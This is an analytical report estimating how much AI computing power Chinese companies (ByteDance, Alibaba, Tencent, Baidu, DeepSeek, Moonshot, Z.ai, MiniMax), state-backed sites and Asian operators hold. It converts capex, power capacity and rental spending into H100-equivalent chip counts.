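Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, spent cautiously in 2025 and very heavily in 2026. Its capex in the third quarter of 2025 was RMB13 billion, 24% less than a year before. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that chip supply was limiting cloud growth in mainland China, but Tencent described its GPU reserves as sufficient, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). These statements could both be true if Tencent had enough chips for its own products but few left to rent to customers.

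Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was RMB81.4 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier and above the RMB55.4 billion that analysts expected. Capex for the first nine months was RMB166.2 billion, or about $25 billion, up 179% from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). These figures also include land, offices and intellectual property, so not all of the money went to chips.

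Tencent's cash payments for capex in the third quarter were lower, at RMB65.1 billion (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said prepayments had been unusually high for two quarters but would fall now that Tencent had signed long-term contracts. So some of the money paid for equipment that had not yet arrived. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) adds that cash spending should stay close to its peak through 2027.

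Money has not solved the shortage of advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power, whether they rented it or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to train as a result. He thinks domestic chips are good enough for inference, which Tencent needs for its chatbot Yuanbao, its workplace agent WorkBuddy and a new WeChat assistant called Xiaowei. Xiaowei has 30 million daily users, and Tencent wants to offer it to all 1.4 billion people on WeChat. Lau also expects equipment prices to be much lower in 2028 than in 2026 and 2027, so the same sum may buy more chips then than it does now.

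Tencent announced an inference chip, Zixiao, in 2021 and has invested in the chip designer Enflame, but its own chips are much less prominent than Alibaba's. Like Alibaba, it builds and leases data centres. By 2014 it was already assembling them from prefabricated modules.

### Baidu

Baidu, which owns China's best-known search engine, spends much less than the other three. Everlyn and colleagues put the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Alibaba spent half of that, and Tencent almost certainly spent most of the rest.

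If the total more than doubled to $20 billion, it was less than $10 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Alibaba spent RMB38.7 billion ($5.4 billion) of that, and Tencent spent about RMB19 billion ($2.7 billion), judging by the 32% drop that Wallstreetcn reported for the following quarter. Baidu therefore spent less than $2 billion, and possibly far less.

Baidu has designed AI chips, called Kunlun, for longer than its rivals, and its subsidiary Kunlunxin also sells them to others. ByteDance has negotiated to buy some, according to *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), from the Russian data-centre news site ServerNews. Baidu doesn't pay another designer's profit margin on its own chips, so each dollar it spends may buy more computing power, an advantage that its spending figures don't reflect. It uses the chips for its Ernie models, search, cloud services and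 driverless taxis. Baidu owns some of its data centres and leases the rest.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Capex in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Below $35 billion | Up to $70 billion for the year | Press reports; 2026 figure under discussion |
| Alibaba | About $17 billion, October 2024 to September 2025 | $17.5 billion, April to September | Company accounts |
| Tencent | About $8 billion, January to September | About $25 billion, January to September | Company accounts; 2025 worked back from growth rate |
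| Baidu | Below $2 billion, April to June | Part of the $10 billion that it and Tencent spent, April to June | Inferred from the three-company total |

### From spending to chips

Analysts can turn capex into a rough number of chips with a short formula:

H100e bought = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ price per H100e

The price has to include the rest of the server, because a chip can't be used without it. Both the price and the share of capex spent on AI servers are uncertain. Capex also pays for buildings, ordinary servers, storage and offices, and none of the four companies publishes that share. The share might plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It should be higher for ByteDance, whose landlords do most of the construction.

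The price per H100e depends mainly on which chips a company can get. An H20 cost about $12,200 and provides 0.15 H100e, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100e, excluding the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far cheaper by this measure. If one costs $50,000, including its share of the server, and counts as 2.5 H100e, the price is $20,000 per H100e.

With these assumptions, the $20 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent in the second quarter of 2026 gives the following results:

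| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on AI servers | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Spending on AI servers | $8 billion | $11 billion | $14 billion |
| Price per H100e | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| H100e bought | 100,000 | 275,000 | 700,000 |

The high result is seven times the low one, mostly because of the price. The high result is also hard to believe, because the three companies would have needed, in three months, one and a half times the 460,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all the Ascend 910Cs for 2025. Even the middle result, if repeated every quarter, would add 1.1 million H100e in a year, as much as Epoch AI originally counted in all of China at the end of 2025. Unless supply grew enormously in 2026, the true figure is probably in the lower half of the range.

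For any given price and share, the result is an upper bound on the chips a company has received. The formula assumes that every dollar for AI servers becomes chips immediately, which is impossible when chips are scarce. Tencent's prepayments count as spending before the equipment arrives. A company that can't get GPUs may buy CPUs in place of some of the planned expansion, or finish a building and leave it partly empty. Scarcity also pushes up prices, so a budget can double while the number of chips hardly changes. It can also keep spending low, as it did at Tencent in 2025, because even a company with plenty of cash will spend little if its suppliers have little to sell.

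The bound applies only to chips that a company buys. Payments for rented chips are generally counted as running costs, not capex, so a company may use much more computing power than its capex suggests. Capex is also a worldwide figure, so some of the chips it covers may be outside China.

Under the same low and high assumptions, ByteDance's $70 billion corresponds to between 350,000 and 2.45 million H100e. The upper figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China at the end of 2025. This range confirms that ByteDance is a very large buyer, but it is too wide to establish how many chips the company has.

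### Counting buildings

Data centres are easier to count than chips. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 of them in China, run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. This excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with completion dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. The total is less than half of the 56 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects in the United States at the end of 2026, but more than the roughly 15 gigawatts in the rest of Asia. Counting individual data centres is useful because earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

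ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the completed capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts. It uses more capacity than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei, according to ServerNews's description of the SemiAnalysis data. Huawei relies mainly on its own buildings.

SemiAnalysis names the tenants of each building and supplements this with the customer mix of the leading operators. A large site built for a single customer is the easiest to attribute, because a planning document, a tender or a local news report may name the company. In a shared building, an analyst can divide the space according to what the landlord discloses about its customers. For example, if one customer takes 60% of an operator's capacity, the analyst might assign it 60 megawatts of a 100-megawatt building. This estimate can be wrong for the individual building even if the share is right for the operator as a whole.

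SemiAnalysis also tracks signed leases separately from delivered space, so that a contract for an unfinished building does not count as capacity in use. This matters for ByteDance because the press often reports its deals long before any servers are installed. ServerNews mentions an unconfirmed agreement between ByteDance and the landlord VNET for 500 megawatts, and ByteDance's talks with operators about another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The talks alone cover more capacity than ByteDance now occupies in all of China.

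Data-centre landlords' accounts cover only part of the market. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. Several of the other large landlords have never been listed anywhere and disclose less. SemiAnalysis sells its building-level data to clients, so most outsiders cannot check how it assigned a particular site. One fifth is the best public estimate of ByteDance's share, but it has no stated margin of error.

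The larger problem is that the survey covers data centres of every kind. The 24 gigawatts include servers that store videos, process payments, run websites and do office work, and SemiAnalysis has not yet added a separate count of AI capacity. If ByteDance's 4.8 gigawatts were full of AI chips at the Horinger campus's rate of about 480 H100e per megawatt, they would provide 2.3 million H100e, more than the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in all of mainland China at the end of 2025. Much of ByteDance's space must therefore contain ordinary servers or older chips, or still lack equipment.

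Data-centre capacity is also a less reliable indicator of the number of chips in China than in the United States. American companies struggle to get enough electricity, so they tend to fill powered buildings quickly. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, but chips are harder to obtain. China's data centres have high vacancy rates despite a shortage of AI capacity, partly because landlords built many older sites for small customers.

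### Single training clusters

No current public figure exists for the largest training cluster of ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026), with data up to 1 October 2026, lists Nvidia clusters around the world by owner, including one in Australia with only 16 GPUs. It lists no cluster owned by any of these companies and mentions ByteDance only as a renter in Malaysia.

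Some older or partial figures exist. ByteDance engineers reported in 2024 that they had trained a model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs in one cluster, which shows what the company could do then but is weak evidence of its present size. Baidu announced in 2025 that it had started up a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips. The State of AI index would not include this cluster because the index counts only Nvidia's chips.

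Capex and chip totals do not show how a company divides its chips among sites. ByteDance's known sites are spread out. It plans to expand in Ulanqab, is building a data centre in Guangling county, near the northern city of Datong, and rents space from the landlord ChinData at another site in the Datong area. No public information shows whether any of these buildings are used together for one training run.

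### Why ByteDance probably comes first

ByteDance leads the other three in both data-centre space and planned spending. The evidence for each is largely independent, since the space figures come from tenancy records and the budget from people who described it to Bloomberg. At their recent pace, Alibaba and Tencent would each spend roughly $35 billion in a year, so the $70 billion ByteDance has discussed would equal the two combined. If ByteDance spent only half of that, it would still be about level with each of them, and more of its money would go into servers because it rents its buildings. Doubao's 345 million users also give it a reason to install chips on this scale.

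ByteDance's lead in chips already installed is less certain. Omdia's figures show it level with Tencent in 2024, and its extra data-centre space could reflect the many videos it stores. ByteDance would lose first place only if it had failed to turn much of its later spending into chips while a rival succeeded. That is possible, but the chip shortage affects its rivals too.

Alibaba is somewhat more likely than Tencent to be second. It spent about twice as much as Tencent in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.4 times as much in the third, and it can install T-Head's chips when imports stop. But Tencent bought as many Nvidia chips as ByteDance in 2024 and outspent Alibaba by 60% in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent may already have overtaken Alibaba, or it could do so if what it has prepaid for is delivered during 2027.

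Baidu's fourth place is more certain. Its capex in the second quarter of 2025 was at most about three-quarters of Tencent's and little more than a third of Alibaba's, in a year when Tencent was spending unusually little. Baidu could have a larger chip stock than either company only if it had made far more Kunlun chips than ChinaTalk's production count allows.

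## Clusters of China's specialist AI developers and state-backed operators

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax make some of China's strongest AI models, but each probably has much less computing power than ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. DeepSeek appears to own most of its chips, while the other three mainly rent. None of them publishes a chip count. Sales figures don't show each company's share, because Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. The best evidence comes from the developers' technical papers, the financial accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax (both listed in Hong Kong), and reports about the power supply of new sites.

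China also has large clusters that the state owns or supports. Many kinds of customers can rent time on them, but there is little public evidence that the leading developers train their main models there.

### The smallest cluster behind a training run

AI developers sometimes publish how many chip-hours a training run took. Dividing by the length of the run gives the number of chips that worked on it:

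Chips in the run = chip-hours ÷ hours the run lasted

According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The run therefore took about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, if all the chips worked throughout. DeepSeek must have had at least 2,048 H800s in one network at the time.

The size of the model and its training data provide a check on the chip-hours. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to change the weight. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main phase of training used 2.664 million of the chip-hours, which means each H800 averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second. That is 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak, a believable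 rate for a large cluster. A rate of 80% would almost certainly have meant that DeepSeek used more chips or more time than it reported.

The 2,048 chips are a minimum for DeepSeek's stock. The company said its figure left out earlier research and experiments, which may have run on other chips at the same time. DeepSeek also needs chips to answer users. In March 2025, it disclosed that serving V3 and its reasoning model R1 had occupied an average of 227 servers over one day, each with eight H800s, or about 1,800 chips in total. These don't necessarily raise the minimum, because V3's training had ended by then and the same chips could have been used for both.

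The number of chips used to train a famous model can also give a minimum far below the size of its developer's cluster. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with 512 H800s, so an estimate based on that stage alone would have implied a cluster a quarter the size of the one used to train V3.

Most developers publish less than DeepSeek did. If they disclose the size of the model and the amount of training data, the same arithmetic gives a rough number of chips, but it requires assumptions about how long the training run took and how efficiently the chips worked. The estimates below for Moonshot and Z.ai assume a 60-day run and the same efficiency as DeepSeek's V3 run.

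| Developer | Model | Released | Chips in the run, as H800s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 | Published by DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | Text-01 | January 2025 | 1,500–2,500 | Published by MiniMax |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 1,700 | 32 billion active weights, 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | about 3,900 | 40 billion active weights, 28.5 trillion tokens |

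A 30-day run would need twice as many chips, and a 120-day run half as many. Still, all four companies could have trained these models on a few thousand good chips each, far fewer than the 12,288 that ByteDance used in one cluster in 2024. A developer's best model is therefore weak evidence that it has a large stock of chips.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first US export controls. In January 2025, when the R1 model became famous, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. A few days later, SemiAnalysis published a more detailed estimate. It also counted about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but thought most were the much weaker H20.

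| Chip | Number, early 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 |

On this estimate, DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had little more than half the computing power that Wang's remark implied. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. It published little of the evidence for the individual chip counts, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The counts are compatible with the V3 training run, which would have used about a tenth of the H100s and H800s.

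This estimate is now nearly two years out of date, but no equally detailed public one has replaced it. Most of the later reports are about chips that DeepSeek wants to install. It plans to build its own one-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) that DeepSeek has also advertised for a senior data-centre engineer there, which is modest evidence but comes from the company itself.

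DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, almost certainly at this campus. The chips would fill only part of it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Their combined computing power of 80,000 H100e would be almost three times what SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer in early 2025.

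Huawei could take more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order for the 950DT, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit Huawei's output of the chip in 2026 to a few hundred thousand, and Huawei has other customers to supply. DeepSeek intends to use the 950DT only to run models, although Huawei designed it with training in mind. It must therefore train its next models elsewhere, and it has not disclosed where or on how many chips.

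### Moonshot

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is private, so it publishes no accounts. It plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, and its prospectus may contain the first reliable figures for its computing spending. Alibaba probably supplies some of its computing. It disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for $800 million, and press reports said Alibaba had paid part of this in cloud-computing credits.

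Moonshot has too few chips to serve its users. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Nine days later, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a successor much larger than K3.

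The few deals with known sizes are small. Financing documents seen by Bloomberg describe an August 2026 contract for Moonshot AI to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers in Qingyang, in western China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 B300s, or 640 H100e. The contract was worth RMB432 million ($64.8 million), about four and a half times the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. The White House has separately accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips.

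In November, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for remote access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the United States announced a rule against such access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If the contract was as long as the one in Qingyang, $150 million would have paid for about 600 chips at the Qingyang price or 2,700 at the American price (1,500 to 6,700 H100e).

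The same month, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters.

These reports don't establish Moonshot's total. A company with a large domestic contract could still look for a few thousand more chips abroad, and journalists are more likely to hear about deals involving restricted hardware. But a company with tens of thousands of Blackwell chips would have little reason to pay such a high price for 256 of them, if the Qingyang documents are genuine.

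### MiniMax

MiniMax, which develops language models and video generators, rents computing power from Alibaba, one of its shareholders. Its purchases from Alibaba's cloud rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, which summarises the prospectus.

A rental price turns that sum into chips:

Average number of chips = spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the period)

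DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per hour for an H800 when it calculated the cost of V3. At that price, $58.4 million pays for 29.2 million chip-hours, or about 4,500 H800s running continuously for nine months. The number of chips would be lower if part of the money went to storage and ordinary servers, and higher if Alibaba gave its partner a discount.

MiniMax may have other suppliers, but its total spending limits how much it can have rented from all of them. It spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, up from $189 million, mainly because it paid more for cloud services to train models, according to the business news site Taibo. Providing its products cost another $59 million. If all $312 million had gone to renting H800s at $2 an hour each, MiniMax would have had about 18,000 on average. Much of the money went to salaries and other costs, so the real average was lower, perhaps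 5,000 to 12,000. It could have been higher only if MiniMax paid well below $2 an hour.

### Z.ai

Z.ai, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, cut its capex by 84%, from RMB462.3 million in 2024 to RMB74.7 million ($10 million) in 2025, while spending more on computing. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* explains that the company mainly leased equipment in 2024 and counted those leases as capex. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, which counts as a running cost, and leased only some equipment. Anyone estimating Z.ai's computing power from capex would have concluded that its growth had almost stopped.

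The company owned or leased little hardware at the end of 2025. Its property and equipment had a book value of RMB656 million, about $90 million. Even if this were all AI servers, it would equal only about 1,100 to 4,600 H100e at the $20,000 to $80,000 per H100e that Chinese buyers might pay.

Z.ai's operating costs would allow for more. Excluding staff pay, they came to about RMB3.1 billion ($436 million) in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for an average of 25,000 H800s if all of it went on computing. Z.ai's actual use was probably well below that. Knowledge Atlas Technology lists its dependence on outside suppliers of computing among its main risks and reports a shortage since February 2026, but does not name the suppliers in its results.

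### From electricity to chips

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre. Estimating how many chips such a site could run requires a realistic figure for the power needed per chip, including overheads.

The cloud company CoreWeave is a good test case because it disclosed both its chips and its power when it went public. At the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs and more than 360 megawatts of active power, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* puts Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, which is almost the same ratio. Both ratios are close to the 1.45 kilowatts that Epoch AI's formula gives for an H100.

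Estimating GPU counts from power capacity works only if the power is in use. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracts for about 1.3 gigawatts, most of it for sites that were not yet running. Dividing that figure by 1.4 kilowatts per GPU would give more than 900,000 GPUs, almost four times the true number.

Huawei's chips need about as much power as an H100 but do less computing with it. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one CloudMatrix system, with 384 Ascend 910Cs, draws about 559 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger implies 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Neither figure includes cooling the building, which adds about 14%, for a total of roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip.

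### Z.ai's gigawatt site

At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt could power about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal to about 460,000 H100e. A cluster of that size would be the largest known in China, with more than five times the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for Horinger in August 2026. It would also have about 20 times the upper bound on the average computing power Z.ai used in 2025.

Z.ai almost certainly has far fewer chips than this at the site. A Bloomberg source said Z.ai had switched on only part of the data centre and had built or was operating several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. If "several" means three to five, and each cluster has only slightly more than 10,000 chips, Z.ai has about 30,000 to 50,000 chips. They would need 50 to 85 megawatts, or 5% to 8% of a gigawatt. Filling the site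 would take about 60 clusters of 10,000 chips.

Most of the gap probably arises because Z.ai's data centre has been built but not filled with chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Z.ai would need about three-quarters of that number to fill the data centre with 910Cs. Huawei also has to supply its own cloud and many larger customers.

The report's wording allows other explanations. "More than 10,000" could mean 11,000 or 40,000, and some of the clusters may be at other sites. The gigawatt could be the planned grid connection or the capacity of the finished buildings. The source also did not name the chipmaker. Huawei is the most likely supplier, since Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Ascend chips, but different chips would change the result.

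Z.ai may not own the site, although The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* describes the company as betting on owning its hardware. At the end of 2025 Z.ai had no outstanding capital commitments and no plans for significant investments in capital assets, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. It also had only RMB2.3 billion in cash, although its share sales in 2026 have raised much more. It is therefore very unlikely to have been paying at that time for a gigawatt data centre that it would finish within seven months. A landlord, a local government or a cloud company may well have paid for the building and perhaps for the chips.

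The report rests entirely on one unnamed person. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The location is not public, so outsiders cannot count the cooling units the way Cottier and Bye did at Horinger. A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is 30,000 to 100,000 chips across all of Z.ai's clusters, or 23,000 to 77,000 H100e if they are 910Cs. The source's description directly supports only the lower end.

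DeepSeek's plans fit the same power calculation better. If a 950DT needs as much power as a 910C, 160,000 of them would use about 270 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the campus's planned gigawatt. This is consistent with reports that the order covers only part of the campus.

### State-backed and shared clusters

One of the largest known state-backed sites is in Zhengzhou, in central China. It is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, a government-backed network that links computing centres and sells their capacity through one online platform. According to Chinese reports, the node has 60,000 AI chips in machines made by the supercomputer company Sugon. Universities, research institutes and companies can rent time there.

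Sugon rated its standard system of 10,240 chips at more than 5 exaflops when it introduced the design in December 2025, or about 490 trillion operations per second per chip. If Sugon measured 16-bit operations, 60,000 of the chips equal about 30,000 H100e. If it measured 8-bit operations, they equal about 15,000. The site could therefore have about as much computing power as SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek in early 2025. However, the 60,000 chips would make up about six of Sugon's standard systems, which may work separately, so they may not all be usable for one training run.

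China's three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run clusters in many provinces. They rent computing power to businesses and public bodies and train their own models. According to The Next Web, China Telecom and Alibaba have built the most so far in China's data-centre expansion. The government is preparing a five-year plan for the expansion worth about RMB2 trillion ($295 billion).

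The carriers have announced the size of several individual sites:

| Carrier and site | Announced | AI chips | 16-bit exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, Hohhot | 2024 | about 20,000 | 6.7 | 6,800 |
| China Mobile, Harbin | 2024 | about 18,000 | 6.9 | 7,000 |
| China Unicom, Xining | 2025 | about 23,000 | 3.6 | 3,600 |

The number format for Xining is an assumption. If it is right, the site has the most chips of the three but only about half the computing power of either of the others. Alibaba's T-Head supplied most of Xining's chips. The figures for all three sites come from the carriers' own announcements, and the sites may have grown since.

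Newer planned projects are much larger. In September 2026 the chip designer Moore Threads announced that it would build a cluster of 100,000 of its GPUs with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com. Both are private-sector companies, but the plan matches government policy. The same week, the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips, as Global Times reported in *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). JD will use the cluster to develop its JoyAI models and to train robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Companies in other industries will be able to rent capacity.

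The announcement did not include a location, completion date or chip model. Moore Threads rates its S5000 training chip at about 1,000 trillion operations per second. If that is an 8-bit figure and the cluster uses this chip, 100,000 of them would equal about 50,000 H100e. Moore Threads says its existing clusters range from thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs, so the project would be a large increase in scale for the company.

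Envision, a Chinese renewable-energy company, says the campus it opened in Ulanqab in August 2026 can support a million GPUs. Global Times reports a planned capacity of two gigawatts, which would allow two kilowatts per GPU, so a million is plausible for the completed campus. Envision has not said how many chips are there now or who uses them.

The leading developers could rent from many of these state-backed sites, but their known arrangements are mostly commercial. MiniMax buys from Alibaba, DeepSeek wants its own campus, and Moonshot has looked for Nvidia chips, which large state sites generally don't offer. Z.ai is the most likely exception, because it already trains on Chinese chips and buys most of its computing from unnamed suppliers, which could include a state-backed site.

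Leading developers also have practical reasons to prefer their own clusters. A large training run needs thousands of identical chips for weeks without interruption, while a public site has to divide its capacity among many customers. Moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes months of software work.

State sites are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. In February 2025 all three carriers and the National Supercomputing Internet began offering them to their own customers. DeepSeek's models therefore run partly on state-owned computing power that DeepSeek does not rent.

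## The largest clusters in the rest of Asia

Japan, South Korea, India and Taiwan can buy Nvidia's best chips, but the running clusters with published sizes across all four total only about 71,000 H100e. Huawei's Horinger campus alone had an estimated 81,000 in August 2026. The Gulf states have announced much larger projects, but most of their chips are not running yet, and American companies will use many of them.

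Most of the counts below come from the State of AI Report's index, which draws mainly on statements by companies and governments. It leaves out clusters whose size nobody has published, such as those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for cloud customers in the region, so the 71,000 H100e is a minimum. Pilz and colleagues found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in their search of public sources. If the index is equally incomplete, the four countries have 350,000 to 700,000 H100e, but that is little better than a guess.

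In the table, a GH200, which is an H200-class GPU joined to an Nvidia CPU, counts as 1 H100e, like the H200.

| Holder | Country | Chips | H100e | Status | Main user | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | 2,000 A100s, 4,000 Hoppers, 5,200 Blackwells | 17,700 | Running | Itself, Japanese companies | Oct 2026 |
| AIST (ABCI 3.0) | Japan | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 | Running | Researchers, companies | Oct 2026 |
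| Datasection | Japan | 5,080 B300 | 12,700 | Being installed | Cloud tenants | Oct 2026 |
| NHN Cloud | South Korea | 7,656 B200 | 19,100 | Running | Government programme | Aug 2026 |
| Naver | South Korea | 4,000 B200 | 10,000 | Running | Itself | Oct 2026 |
| Kakao | South Korea | 2,040 B200 | 5,100 | Running | Government programme | Oct 2026 |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | 1,000 B200 | 2,500 | Running | Korean developers | Oct 2026 |
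| National programme | South Korea | 260,000, mixed | up to 650,000 | Announced | Manufacturers, Naver, government | Oct 2025 |
| Yotta | India | 8,192 H100 | 8,200 | Running | Sarvam and others | Nov 2025 |
| Yotta, Greater Noida | India | 20,736 B300 | 51,800 | Announced | Cloud tenants | Oct 2026 |
| Reliance | India | 450,000 GB200 (estimate) | 1.1 million | Announced | Itself, cloud tenants | 2025 |
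| NCHC | Taiwan | 1,760 H200, 144 GB200 | 2,100 | Running | Researchers | Sep 2026 |
| Foxconn | Taiwan | 10,000 GB300 | 25,000 | Announced | Taiwanese industry | Oct 2026 |
| Firebird | Armenia | 6,144 B200 | 15,400 | Running | Cloud tenants | Aug 2026 |
| G42 (Stargate UAE) | UAE | 35,000 GB300 | 87,500 | Being installed | OpenAI | Oct 2026 |
| Humain, first phase | Saudi Arabia | 18,000 GB300 | 45,000 | Announced | Cloud tenants | Oct 2026 |
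| Humain, expansion | Saudi Arabia | 27,000 Blackwell and Rubin | at least 67,500 | Announced | Unnamed US customer | Oct 2026 |
| Nscale, Sines | Portugal | 12,600 GB300 | 31,500 | Running | Microsoft | Sep 2026 |
| JUPITER | Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | Running | Scientists | June 2026 |

The Korean rows overlap, because the national programme includes at least NHN's chips.

### Japan

The telecom company SoftBank has the largest published stock of AI chips in Japan. It has bought more than 11,000 Nvidia GPUs in four batches since 2023, though these may not form one cluster. The newest two batches, about 4,000 B200s and 1,224 GB200s, make up less than half of the chips but about three-quarters of the computing power. SoftBank trains Japanese-language models on its chips and rents capacity to other companies.

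Japan's national research institute for industrial technology, AIST, owns ABCI 3.0, a cluster of 6,128 H200s. Universities, start-ups and large companies can apply for time on it. The cluster is about as powerful as one of the sites that China Mobile announced in 2024.

Sakura Internet, a cloud company, is the main private supplier that the Japanese government has subsidised. In 2024 it planned to have about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2027. The state would pay up to half of the roughly ¥100 billion investment. Sakura's best-documented cluster, SAKURAONE, has only 800 H100s.

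Datasection, a smaller Tokyo company, is installing 5,080 B300s in nearby Inzai. This would give it more computing power than ABCI 3.0, but much of its business is with foreign customers. Press reports in late 2025 named Tencent as the main user of its Blackwell chips. Datasection has also announced 10,000 B300s in Sydney and 4,696 B200s in Bangkok.

### South Korea

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Naver, the country's leading search company, was to get 60,000, and Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government about 50,000 each. Samsung wanted its GPUs mainly for designing and making chips, and Hyundai wanted them for cars, factories and robots, so only part of the 260,000 was meant for training large language models.

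Some of the 260,000 chips are RTX PRO 6000s, a cheaper Blackwell model equivalent to only about 0.5 H100e each. The programme would total 650,000 H100e if every chip were a full-size Blackwell, but 390,000 if half were RTX PRO 6000s.

By October 2026, the publicly reported running clusters of NHN, Naver, Kakao and SK Telecom had about 14,700 B200s in total. Even if all of them count towards the programme, that is less than 6% of the programme's 260,000 chips. The State of AI Report lists no running cluster for Samsung or Hyundai, though either company could have installed chips without publishing a number.

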